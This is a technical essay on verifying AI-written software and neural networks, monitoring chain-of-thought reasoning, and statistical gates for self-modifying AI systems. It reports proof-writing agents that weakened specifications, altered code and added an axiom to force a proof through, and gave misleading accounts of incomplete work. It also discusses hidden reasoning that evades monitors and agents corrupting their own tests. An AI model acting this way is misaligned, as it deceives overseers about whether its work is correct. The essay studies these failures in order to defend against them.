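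If both authors had worked all 102 days, they would have spent 204 working days, or a little under one person-year. That includes building their framework, so it should be compared with seL4's 20 person-years. The two kernels and theorems differ, and the xv6 team could use logics and hardware models that did not exist in 2009. But a twentyfold difference is too large for those advantages alone to explain, given that the proof itself is eight times as long.

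The proof covers the actual bytes of the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the C compiler. It also exposed 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in a bundled search program. One bug made the kernel mishandle memory on any hardware that follows the official specification. The developers had missed it in testing because they had run xv6 only on an emulator that starts in a different mode. Another bug could make the kernel lose track of disk space until the next restart if two processes deleted and created files at the same moment.

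Other projects report savings of a similar size. SafeJIT took one researcher four weeks and has 485,000 lines of proof for 6,500 lines of C. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, took five weeks to go from application code, through a verified compiler, to a processor design ready for manufacture, using a small group of agents and consumer AI subscriptions. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes how an agent wrote a 7,800-line proof about one stage of a compiler in about four days. A comparable proof had taken the author several months by hand.

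For self-modification, the effort of redoing a proof matters more than the effort of the first proof. Any edit to the xv6 kernel moves code to new addresses and breaks proofs throughout the project. Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved to a new version of the kernel 26 times. In the 25 cases they could measure, the median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two short prompts. The slowest took 12.2 hours because the kernel had gained a new check and the specification had to change with it. Requiring a complete new proof for every modification would once have stopped development, but for a program like xv6 and edits of this size, it would now cause a delay of about half an hour.

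Larger changes remain slow. Strengthening an invariant or a specification can affect hundreds of files, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich call this the slowest part of the work. When they were still working out what a specification should contain, each failed attempt and revision took about an hour and typically exposed only one problem.

### What the people still had to supply

Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts to the agents, about 160,000 words. Half were 13 words or shorter and mostly just named the next function to prove. The long ones mostly contained design decisions. The agents wrote specifications for the file system in terms of the raw contents of disk blocks, and these specifications soon became too complicated to use. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to make the agents introduce the concepts of file, directory and directory tree, after which the agents finished the proofs. The agents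 also needed help deciding which part of the kernel controls which data when several processors run at once.

Several times, an agent spent days adding lemmas and case distinctions without getting closer to its goal. The authors then discarded the work and started again with a more precise statement of what they wanted. Three parts of the project took three attempts. The authors attribute these failures to their own incomplete understanding of the problem, which improved partly through watching the agents fail.

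Agents trying to finish a proof may also change what they are proving. One agent, working on a function with an undiscovered bug, altered the kernel's code and added an axiom that covered the gap. Early in the project, when specifications and proofs were in the same files, agents would weaken a specification to make its proof easier. The authors moved them into separate files and told the agents which ones not to change. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* also warns that models can silently weaken a theorem. A proof assistant does not prevent this, because a proof of the weaker theorem is still valid.

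The worst case in the xv6 project involved recovery from a power failure. The agents had proved a theorem that the file system survives crashes, and Rocq had accepted the proof. But the theorem assumed that the disk contained a fresh copy of the original files after every restart, so it did not cover anything a user had saved. An agent had noted this in a long design document that the authors had not read in full. They learned of the gap near the end of the project, when they asked an agent to file away the notes on completed work and it reported that this part was not complete.

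Ebner needed far fewer words for SafeJIT, about 17,000 characters in some 180 prompts, and 68 of those prompts were variants of "Excellent work, please continue!" A few of the others changed the whole project. On the fifth day Ebner noticed that the agent was not using separation logic, a method for reasoning about one part of memory without mentioning the rest. The agent then had to convert about 28,000 lines of proof. Hickey describes the same division of labour as a deliberate method, in which people deal only with statements, designs and rulings, and nobody has to read the proofs.

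### Errors that a proof does not reach

The theorem about xv6 limits which outputs may appear on the screen. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the system may print those words or one of a few error messages. It may also print nothing, because Kaashoek and Zeldovich have not proved that the kernel ever makes progress. Nor have they proved that one process's data cannot leak to another. As with CakeML's theorem, it takes an ordinary test run to show that the system does anything useful.

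Every such theorem also depends on a trusted core. For xv6 this includes Rocq's proof checker, a script that copies the kernel's bytes into Rocq, and a model of the processor, memory and devices. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared the model with an emulator and two real processor designs on 77 small tests and found 35 discrepancies. In one, their model disk carried out requests in order, while the emulated disk could reorder them. They corrected the model and had to revise the proof about the disk driver.

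An error in such a model can hide an error in the program. Ebner's first model of a running process had no instruction cache. Sewell and colleagues list the same omission as a limit of their own proof. SafeJIT was provably safe in Ebner's model, but on a real processor it could have run outdated instructions, because it ignored the error when a request to clear the cache failed. The model and the program also both assumed that all memory addresses were small. An agent based on a different AI model found both problems within minutes when Ebner asked it to attack the safety claim. Once Ebner's agents had corrected the model, the old proofs failed at the places where the code was wrong. The agent that wrote the proofs had also written the model, so the model used to judge the program contained the same mistake as the program.

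The software that runs a verified program can also have bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a test of lean-zip, a file-compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. The library's main theorem states that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for files below one gigabyte. The tester had an agent run the library on more than 105 million malformed or random inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To reserve space for $n$ bytes, the runtime adds 24 for its own records. If $n$ is $2^{64}-1$, the largest number the machine can represent, the sum wraps round to 23. The program then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read a practically unlimited number into them. A 156-byte file triggered this error in every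 version of Lean that existed at the time.

The same test made the library run out of memory and crash. This bug was in the code that reads archive file headers, about which the agents had proved nothing. Neither bug contradicts the theorem, which is about files that the library compressed itself, whereas an attacker would send a different kind of file.

These results support using proofs, since the attacks failed wherever a proof applied. They also show that the remaining errors are concentrated in the statement of the theorem and in the trusted core, and that adding agents does not automatically remove them. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built verified programs that check the answers of other reasoning software. In several cases an agent's work was wrong even though it passed all of the agent's own tests, and one checker could still print the wrong verdict after its proof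 was complete. Independent reviews and deliberately planted errors exposed these problems. The experiment no longer relies on anything the agents report about their own work, but it still relies on the specifications and on the tools that stop agents from changing them.

Reading a specification can take as long as reading the program. To understand the theorem about xv6's screen output, a reader needs 4,627 lines of definitions and another 21,212 lines that describe the processor. The kernel itself has 6,657 lines. Many of the definitions describe hardware and can be reused for other programs, and the reader can skip the remaining 1.5 million lines of proof. But for a small program, the theorem is not much shorter than the code. In *VeruSAGE*, Yang, Neamtu and colleagues (2025) found a similar imbalance in 849 proof tasks from real systems, which averaged 496 lines of specification and 50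 lines of proof. The best AI agent of 2025 could complete over 80% of these tasks, but it was given the specifications.

Writing a single specification for a whole class of changes can save this effort. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* did this for translations from Rocq to Lean. A program generated the correctness condition for each of 1,276 statements in a textbook, and AI models produced the translations and proofs. People spent about two working days on the six hardest statements, whereas doing the whole task by hand would have taken an estimated 2.75 person-years. The same approach would work for any modification that should leave behaviour unchanged, such as a faster version of a planner.

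Even this condition was easy to get wrong. Theorem Labs first considered the usual mathematical notion of equivalence, under which all true statements are equivalent. A translator could then have replaced "my C++ compiler is correct" with "true" and proved the translation valid. Theorem Labs therefore also had to require that the parts of the two statements correspond.

Most improvements that people want from an AI system change its behaviour, so the specification cannot simply require the new version to behave like the old one. Some improvements change a neural network, for which nobody has a definition of correct behaviour comparable to a compiler's. Even for the file-store agent's planner, which is ordinary software, quick proofs solve only part of the problem. Agents could probably now prove within hours that the patched planner puts an approval before every deletion, but the patch that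 reused old approvals would pass that check.

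## Why learned systems resist proof, and what a new architecture invalidates

To prove something about a program, engineers need a precise statement to prove and a text they can reason about. They have both for a compiler but neither for a large language model. There is no agreed formal definition of "harmless", and the model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that no engineer chose. Solving one of these problems would not solve the other.

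### Writing "harmless" in a form that a program can check

A specification must be precise, but a verifier also needs a condition it can calculate from the system's inputs and outputs. Engineers could define a harmless plan as one that everybody it affects would accept if they understood its consequences. Many people might agree with that definition, but no program can evaluate it, so researchers look for a substitute.

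One such substitute is safeNLP, a set of test problems in a yearly contest for tools that prove properties of neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how its designers built it. Some of the problems concern whether a chatbot recognises that a user is asking if it is human. The designers took such questions, generated rewordings with the same meaning, and used a language model to convert each rewording into 30 numbers, the coordinates of a point in 30-dimensional space. They drew the smallest box that contained all the rewordings of one question. The specification requires a small neural network to classify every point in that box correctly.

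In 2026 the two best tools settled all 1,080 of these problems. They proved the property for 418 boxes and found a misclassified point in each of the other 662. But such a point may not correspond to any sentence, and a user's rewording may lie outside the box. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers. A chatbot could therefore fail to recognise the question even if all 1,080 proofs had succeeded.

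### What network verifiers prove

The most common problem in the contest is whether a small change to an input can change a network's answer. For an image $x_0$ and a small number $\varepsilon$, the property is

$$|x_i-x_{0,i}|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every pixel } i\ \Longrightarrow\ \mathrm{label}(x)=\mathrm{label}(x_0).$$

A proof covers every image in this small region, far more than anyone could test, but none outside it. It also doesn't show that the label is right.

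Most of the difficulty comes from a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose a tiny network takes a number $x$ between −1 and 1 and outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. A verifier first bounds each term separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, which only proves that the sum is at most 2. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If $x$ is positive, the second term is 0, and if $x$ is negative, the first term is 0, so the output is at most 1 either way. With $n$ ReLUs there can be $2^n$ cases.

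*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states that exact verification is NP-complete for networks with ReLUs. A method that was fast for every network would also quickly solve a large family of famously hard problems, and nobody knows such a method. Verification is this hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 0 standing for false and 1 for true. If the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, the term $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b-(1-c))$ is 0 when this condition holds and 1 when it fails. The term $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2a-1)$ is 0 only when $a$ is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that can tell whether all such terms can be 0 at once can therefore solve the puzzle.

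This is a milder obstacle than undecidability. A verifier with enough time will always finish on a fixed network of this kind, and typical cases can be much easier than the worst ones. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of 45 experimental networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs, while earlier tools could handle only 10 to 20. 300 ReLUs allow about $10^{90}$ cases, but the new tool could ignore many of the ReLUs. One property is that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. Engineers can write this down because the network's five inputs describe the two aircraft's positions and motion. Some of the original checks took days, but in 2026 three tools solved all 186 verification problems about these networks, with less than two minutes for each.

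The winner of the 2026 contest settled 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The largest network, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million learned numbers, and the winner solved all 18 problems about it, though some let only one pixel change. Results were much weaker for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The contest's two image transformers had only 68,000 and 76,000 learned numbers, and their designers had replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. The winner proved 123 of the 200 properties for these two networks.

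Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. That may be a real advance, but the contest could hardly have detected a mistake, because the designers had removed almost every image with a known counterexample. The organisers eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. ACT lost points for ten wrong or unsupported answers on other problems. The runner-up, Vibecheck, received no such penalties, and its developers had written it with Claude Code in two months. AI can evidently help build better verifiers, but the gap between 76,000 numbers and billions is still very large.

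Language adds another difficulty because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 pieces. A verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try them all, so a practical proof has to use some structure in the inputs or the model.

### Proofs based on how a network works

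In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used a model's structure to prove claims about its performance. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a network has learned. The researchers trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. Checking all 16.8 million inputs proves a model's exact accuracy, but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations per model.

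The models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copy the number that receives the most attention. For a network with this layout, the proof only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers, which are the largest, the last, and one other, because a model that gets the relevant simple inputs right must also get right the inputs that mix more numbers. This cut the work by a factor of four million, to about $2^{25}$ operations, and still proved an accuracy of at least 95.3%.

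Shorter proofs relied more heavily on the explanation of how the models work. At about $2^{21}$ operations, the best proof guaranteed only 70% accuracy, and some of the 102 proof methods guaranteed almost nothing. A proof must allow for the worst possible behavior in any part of the network that remains unexplained. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, each approximation was good, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. They suspect that such errors often stay small for reasons that have no short explanation. If so, proofs about deeper networks will be much harder, since the errors can grow at every layer.

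Later work has covered only parts of larger models. *Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 paper on interpretability, lists two follow-ups to the method and treats it as a way of grading explanations. For small regions around individual inputs, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds on attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million learned numbers. This is a real advance from picking the largest of four numbers, but it is still very far from a proof about what a language model will do.

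### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to prove things about an AI system's effects on the world. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that proof is the only path to controllable AI of human-level generality. The following year David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a broader framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts. A world model $W$ describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification $S$ states what must not happen, and a verifier shows that the system meets $S$ according to $W$. A typical guarantee has the form

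$$\Pr\nolimits_W[\text{the system violates } S]\le\delta.$$

The world model should cover every effect that matters to $S$, though it can leave out the rest, and it should be conservative where it is uncertain. For the file-store agent, $W$ would have to include how employees use files, and $S$ would have to define which losses count.

Tegmark also hopes to avoid verifying networks directly. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes a network that learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted its algorithm as Python code, and his group then proved the code correct for all numbers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) illustrates a limit of this approach by noting that a physicist can usually write down an algorithm for steering a rocket, but not the one they use to recognise their mother.

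Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is the most detailed criticism. His main objection is that proofs apply to symbols, while the harms people fear happen in the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its software. By one estimate, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

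Dickson also doubts that anyone can build the world models. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Measurement is also a problem, since a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Even a correct proof about a DNA-making machine would not show that the physical machine matches the one in the proof.

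One reader replied that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. Their example is a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and proving that requires no simulation of a human body. This reply works for pathogens on a list, but not for a new sequence whose effects nobody knows, which a capable AI might well design.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replied that engineers should design systems so that proofs are possible, and that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday phenomena. Another commenter objected that knowing the laws is not enough, because nobody could use quantum theory alone to predict in detail how water freezes under pressure. A supporter of software proofs raised a harder objection. A program might send a database server on the internet a series of ordinary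 requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug. To rule this out, the specification would need to describe every way the program could harm any other system. Omohundro then explained that he had the narrower aim of protecting software, cryptography and hardware against attacks by AI.

Omohundro expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and the falling cost of software proofs shows he was right about the direction. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs. His doubt was about world models and specifications, and the evidence there still favours him. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the biological modelling would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He doesn't mean the number literally, and AI may speed up the science, but better theorem provers don't supply the missing biological knowledge.

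In 2026 researchers were still working out how to obtain suitable world models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn to predict their surroundings while building a simpler symbolic model that a verifier can analyse. It cites promising results on parts of this plan but no complete system. Yu (2026) surveys 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that accurate predictions do not make a learned world model safe. Errors can enter through its observations, its memory or the way it evaluates plans, and they can persist when the model is updated.

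The narrower version of the programme is more practical and suits systems that change. Omohundro describes an untrusted AI that submits each design or action with a proof for a small trusted program to check. This guarantee still holds if an AI with a different architecture replaces the first.

### Which evidence survives a new architecture

Safety evidence carries over to a new architecture only if the facts it relies on are still true. Suppose the company replaces the language model in its file-store agent with one with a different architecture. A proof that the permission system blocks unapproved deletions doesn't depend on the model, so it still holds as long as the new model has to go through the same system. The company can also reuse its test questions, but it has to run them again on the new model.

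The proofs by Gross and colleagues fall in between. Each combines a general argument, which holds for any weights in a transformer of that layout, with a calculation for one particular set of weights. Gross and colleagues could therefore use the same argument for all 151 models and repeat only the calculation. The argument depends on the network having a single attention layer and nothing else, so adding another layer or any other component of ordinary transformers would require a new argument.

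A redesign can make a network harder to verify even if it doesn't change any outputs. Ladner and colleagues describe Relusplitter, a program that turns a network into an equivalent one whose properties are harder to prove. The properties still hold, but a verifier that could prove them before may now run out of time. Some verifiers can't process the new design at all if it uses a component they don't support.

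Some of the most useful evidence about current language models depends on their reasoning in readable text, called a chain of thought. A standard transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each word piece it produces. To reason for longer, it writes out intermediate steps and reads them back, and a person or another model can monitor what it writes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, calls this a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety.

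*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers how developers could base a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) on monitoring a model's written reasoning. They would have to show that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without writing down its reasoning, and that a monitor can understand that reasoning.

Suppose the file-store agent's new model passes long lists of numbers back to itself instead of words. It may plan better than the old model and pass every test, but neither part of the safety case still holds. The limits on what the old model could do without written reasoning are little evidence about a model that can reason at length without writing. The monitor has nothing to read, and its record of catching bad plans applies only to the old model. If the gate measures only the quality of the plans, it will still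 accept the replacement. To prevent this, the company would have to make readable reasoning part of the invariant and give up whatever performance the hidden reasoning would have added.

The *Roadmap* also mentions the option of training a second model to translate the hidden reasoning into text. The company would then need evidence that the translations are accurate. It could give the agent a known fact and check whether the translation mentions it, but success with planted facts would not show that the translator also reveals a plan the agent formed by itself.

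Monitoring can also weaken without a change of architecture. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that recent models can do more without a chain of thought, so their written reasoning may leave out information that a monitor needs. It found that training specifically for monitorability helps, whether or not a model's reasoning had become less informative. The paper does not yet establish how well the improvement survives further training, which matters for a system that keeps retraining itself.

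Interpretability tools depend even more closely on one model. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the numbers inside a model as a short list of active "features", each with a label in plain language. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give its form at layer $k$ as

$$\mathrm{SAE}_k(H_k)=W_k^{\mathrm{dec}}\,\phi\big(W_k^{\mathrm{enc}}H_k+b_k^{\mathrm{enc}}\big)+b_k^{\mathrm{dec}}\approx H_k,$$

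where $H_k$ holds the model's internal numbers, $\phi$ keeps only a few features active, and developers train the matrices $W_k$ and the numbers $b_k$ separately for each layer. If the new model's layers have a different width, the matrices don't even fit. If the width is the same but the weights are new, the tool will still produce a list of features, but there is no reason to trust the labels.

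These tools can be unreliable even on the model they were built for. In one of Ladner and Althoff's examples, a sentence about growing a pathogen activates features about bacterial culture. After a slight rewording, the main features concern workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would let the request through. Ladner and Althoff also measured how many of the 20 strongest features remained after they replaced one word with a synonym. In the worst layer of GPT-2, the overlap was equivalent to 8 or 9 features, and after a full paraphrase it was about 2. Some of this instability comes from the model itself, which changed its predicted next word for 21% of the single-word replacements.

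Ladner and Althoff retrained one of the autoencoders to be easier to verify, which reduced the proven upper limit on its error by about 90%. Even so, they could guarantee continued activity for only two or three of the 20 features. They also had to work one layer at a time, because verifiers cannot yet handle the whole model. After a change of architecture, the company would have to train new autoencoders and label their features again. It would also need to test whether those features predict bad behaviour in the new model, since a feature that predicted unapproved deletions in the old one may have no counterpart.

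## How testing errors add up over many changes

When engineers cannot prove that a new version of a system is good, they test it, and a test sometimes passes a bad version. A company that replaces its software twice a year can live with a small chance of this. A system that modifies itself may go through a thousand versions, and each decision is another chance of a mistake. If the gate has a 0.1% chance of accepting a bad modification at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake is

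$$(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.37.$$

The worry goes back to a chapter on AI as a factor in global risk, which Yudkowsky (2006) drafted for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The chapter considers an AI that wants to keep its goals but might make a mistake while rewriting itself. Engineers who design a chip with 155 million transistors face a similar problem because they cannot patch it afterwards, so they prove the design correct. A machine-checked proof is as reliable with ten billion steps as with ten. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI could keep its goals through many self-modifications by checking the changes in a similar way. The chapter does not calculate how errors add up. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote that an AI might have to make a million code changes in a row without a catastrophic effect.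 If each change had a 0.1% chance of causing one, the chance of making them all safely would be less than 1 in $10^{434}$.

### Whether the mistakes are independent

These figures change a lot if the mistakes have a common cause. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company's test suite has a blind spot, and that the gate accepts a bad change in 1% of rounds if it does and never otherwise. The average error rate is still 0.1% per round, but the chance of 1,000 rounds without a mistake is now about 90%. The expected number of mistakes is still one, but there are usually none and occasionally about ten.

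A good track record is also more informative when the tests may have a blind spot. If the engineers would notice a bad change, 100 clean rounds reduce the chance of a blind spot from 10% to about 4%. But when errors are independent and their rate is known, a clean record is no reason to expect fewer of them in future.

Later versions may also repair earlier mistakes, so a bug in the fourth version won't necessarily survive a million further changes. Ordinary software, for example, gets better even though programmers keep adding bugs to it. But a bug in the part of the system that judges changes can lead the system to reject a fix for that bug or to approve more bugs.

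Proofs avoid this compounding because nearly all their errors have a common cause. If every change comes with a proof from the same axioms, and the same program checks all the proofs, the main risk is that the axioms or the checker are wrong. If the chance of that is 0.1%, it is still 0.1% after a million changes. Tests have common causes of error too, such as a badly chosen set of tasks, but each round of testing also adds new random error, which statisticians have a standard way to limit.

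### A budget for mistakes

The method is to decide in advance how large the total chance of a mistake may be, and to give each round a share of it. The shares have to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite however many rounds there are. For a total of 5%, shared in proportion to $1/k^2$, round $k$ gets

$$\alpha_k=0.05\cdot\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2},$$

because $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots=\pi^2/6$. The gate may then wrongly accept a change with a probability of 3.04% in round 1, 0.76% in round 2, and about 1 in 329,000 in round 100. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the total stays below 5% even if the rounds influence one another. Each round's test does have to be valid given everything that happened before it.

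Stricter rounds need more tests. Suppose that the engineers run the old and new versions on the same $n$ tasks, with each score between 0 and 1, and calculate the average gain $g$. By an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, a version that is no better than the old one shows an average gain of $g$ or more with a probability of at most $e^{-ng^2/2}$. To keep this below $\alpha_k$, they need

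$$n\ge\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha_k)}{g^2}.$$

Accepting an observed gain of 2 percentage points requires about 17,500 fresh tasks in round 1 and about 63,500 in round 100. The number of tasks grows only with the logarithm of the round number $k$, so round 1,000 requires about 86,500. But because each round needs new tasks, the first 100 rounds together would use about 5.4 million. Small gains are a bigger problem than late rounds, because halving the gain quadruples the number required.

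These figures are for an observed gain. If the true gain is exactly 2 points, the observed gain will be below 2 points about half the time. With the same test, about 57,000 tasks in round 1 and 129,000 in round 100 are enough to accept such an improvement with 90% probability. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, so sharper tests often need fewer tasks, especially when the two versions get the same score on most of them.

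### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses such a budget to replace the proof that a Gödel machine requires. Its gate starts from the null hypothesis that the candidate is no better than the current version, and installs the candidate only if the evidence against this is strong enough. Before examining any of that evidence, the system freezes both versions and the scoring rule, and records the share $\alpha_k$ as used, even if the attempt later fails.

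One way to measure the evidence is to treat each task as a bet. An imaginary gambler starts with \$1 and stakes a fixed fraction of the current total, such as 20%, on the candidate doing better on the next task. A win multiplies the money by 1.2, a loss multiplies it by 0.8, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the gambler ever turns \$1 into $1/\alpha_k$ dollars is at most $\alpha_k$. The gate accepts the candidate if the money reaches that amount. It can check after every task and stop early without weakening the guarantee. With the 5% budget above, the gambler has to reach \$33 in round 1, which takes 20 straight wins, and \$329,000 in round 100, which takes 70.

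Wu and colleagues prove that, with an error budget of 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change in an unlimited series raises the expected score. The proof does not guarantee that the gate will accept any changes. The guarantee no longer holds if an agent can corrupt its own tests, so the scoring program, the test data and the record of the budget must also belong to the trusted core.

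Experiments with the Statistical Gödel Machine give mixed evidence on how much its overall error budget helps. In one experiment, a program adjusted its own settings for calculating integrals over 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each. A gate that accepted any change that did better on eight trial tasks accepted at least one bad change in 76.5% of the runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted none and ended with a slightly higher success rate (77.7% against 75.8%), but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. A simpler gate that allowed a 5% error in each round, with no overall budget, also accepted no bad changes and needed fewer evaluations than the Statistical Gödel Machine.

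In a second set of simulations, the budget did reduce the share of runs with a mistake, from about 4% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were changes with no effect, which do little harm. The budget also blocked real improvements. When the largest available gains were small, the gate with the budget accepted 0.3 improvements per run, compared with 1.3 for the simpler gate. The simpler gate has no long-run guarantee, but 40 rounds were too few for this to matter much.

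Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier that was still in training. The gate accepted a version trained at a lower learning rate, which was 11.9 points more accurate on 25,000 random draws from a pool of images. Training then continued from that version. The next candidate scored 0.4 points higher during development, but on fresh draws it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the gate rejected it. The test shows that the procedure can run, but two decisions are far too few to measure an error rate. In the 2026 revision, Wu and colleagues no longer count some acceptances they had reported on other tasks, because the statistical bounds did not support them.

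### Allowing some bad updates

A gate that must avoid even one mistake over its lifetime will reject many good changes. TRUST, a gate described by Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, limits the proportion of mistakes instead. An update counts as a mistake if it lowers the true average score by at least a chosen margin $\varepsilon$. The "false evolution rate" is

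$$\mathrm{FER}_\varepsilon=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{accepted updates that lose at least }\varepsilon}{\text{all accepted updates}}\right],$$

where the fraction is 0 if the gate accepts nothing. Gao and colleagues prove that TRUST keeps this rate below a limit $q$ that the designers choose.

TRUST measures evidence by the same kind of betting, but its null hypothesis is that the candidate loses at least $\varepsilon$. A candidate therefore has to show only that it is not much worse than the current version. The test also gets easier as the system accepts more updates, because one mistake among many acceptances is a smaller proportion. If $c_t$ is the part of the budget spent in round $t$ and $R$ is the number of updates accepted so far, the permitted error in that round is

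$$\alpha_t=c_t\,(R+1).$$

If the error limit $q=0.30$ is divided evenly over 30 rounds, each round gets 0.01. The first test then allows a 1% error rate, and a test after four acceptances allows 5%. A language model can give a larger share of $q$ to candidates that look promising. If its choices are poor, the system misses improvements, but the limit $q$ still holds.

New tasks are expensive to obtain, so TRUST draws from the same pool in every round. This biases the tests, because the system has access to earlier results and may propose changes that suit those particular tasks. TRUST corrects for this by requiring more evidence when a task is likely to have appeared before. In the experiments, a candidate had to show that it lost less than 10 points, and the standard correction lowered that limit to 8 if every task had already appeared. The guarantee holds only if the bias is no larger than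 the correction, and Gao and colleagues do not have a way to find the right size from data. In one set of runs, 23% of accepted updates failed to improve the system when no correction was used, compared with 10% under the standard correction and none under one three times as large.

The main experiment compared TRUST with a greedy gate, which accepts any candidate with a higher score on the sampled tasks. Agents based on the language models DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash rewrote parts of their own scaffolds for 30 rounds. They worked on HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several documents), DROP (reading comprehension with some arithmetic) and APPS (programming problems). Each combination of model and benchmark had 200 tasks for the gate, another 300 for measuring the results, and five runs.

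On average, 45.59% of the updates that the greedy gate accepted failed to improve the agent, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. The greedy gate accepted about half of the real improvements it tested and TRUST only about a seventh, yet TRUST's agents gained slightly more on average, 24.8 points against 23.6. They had fewer setbacks to make up for. The greedy agents' largest fall from an earlier peak averaged 5 points, compared with 0.05 for TRUST's agents.

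Most of the drop in bad updates seems to come from using any proper statistical test. A rival gate called PACE, which tests each round separately and has no overall budget, had even fewer bad updates, about 1.1%, with an average gain of 22.4 points. The measure of bad updates is rough, since 300 tasks are too few to tell a tiny gain from a tiny loss. Of the two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine in the comparison, one accepted no updates and the other accepted three across all its runs. This is expected with only 200 tasks, because under the 5% budget above, Hoeffding's inequality would require an observed gain of 19 points in round 1 and 32 points by round 30.

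Gao and colleagues prove a much weaker result than they observed. With their settings, the theorem allows up to 30% of accepted updates to lose 10 points or more. An update that loses 9 points does not count as a mistake, so a series of such updates could ruin the agent without breaking the guarantee. In 2021, Jean Feng and co-workers studied this kind of gradual decline in medical prediction software and called it "bio-creep".

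### A ceiling on useful acceptances

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that gates based on testing face a more basic limit. Let $\delta_n$ be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe change in round $n$, and let $t_n$ be the chance that it accepts a safe one. A system that is to keep improving safely should satisfy both

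$$\sum_{n}\delta_n<\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{n}t_n=\infty.$$

The first condition keeps the total risk finite, and the second lets the system accept improvements without end.

The theorem is about classifiers, meaning gates that take some measurements of a proposed change and accept it if they look safe enough. It assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that no set of measurements occurs only with safe ones. A classifier can then make $\delta_n$ smaller only by also making $t_n$ smaller. Scrivens expresses this as

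$$t_n\le C\,\delta_n^{\beta},\qquad 0<\beta<1,$$

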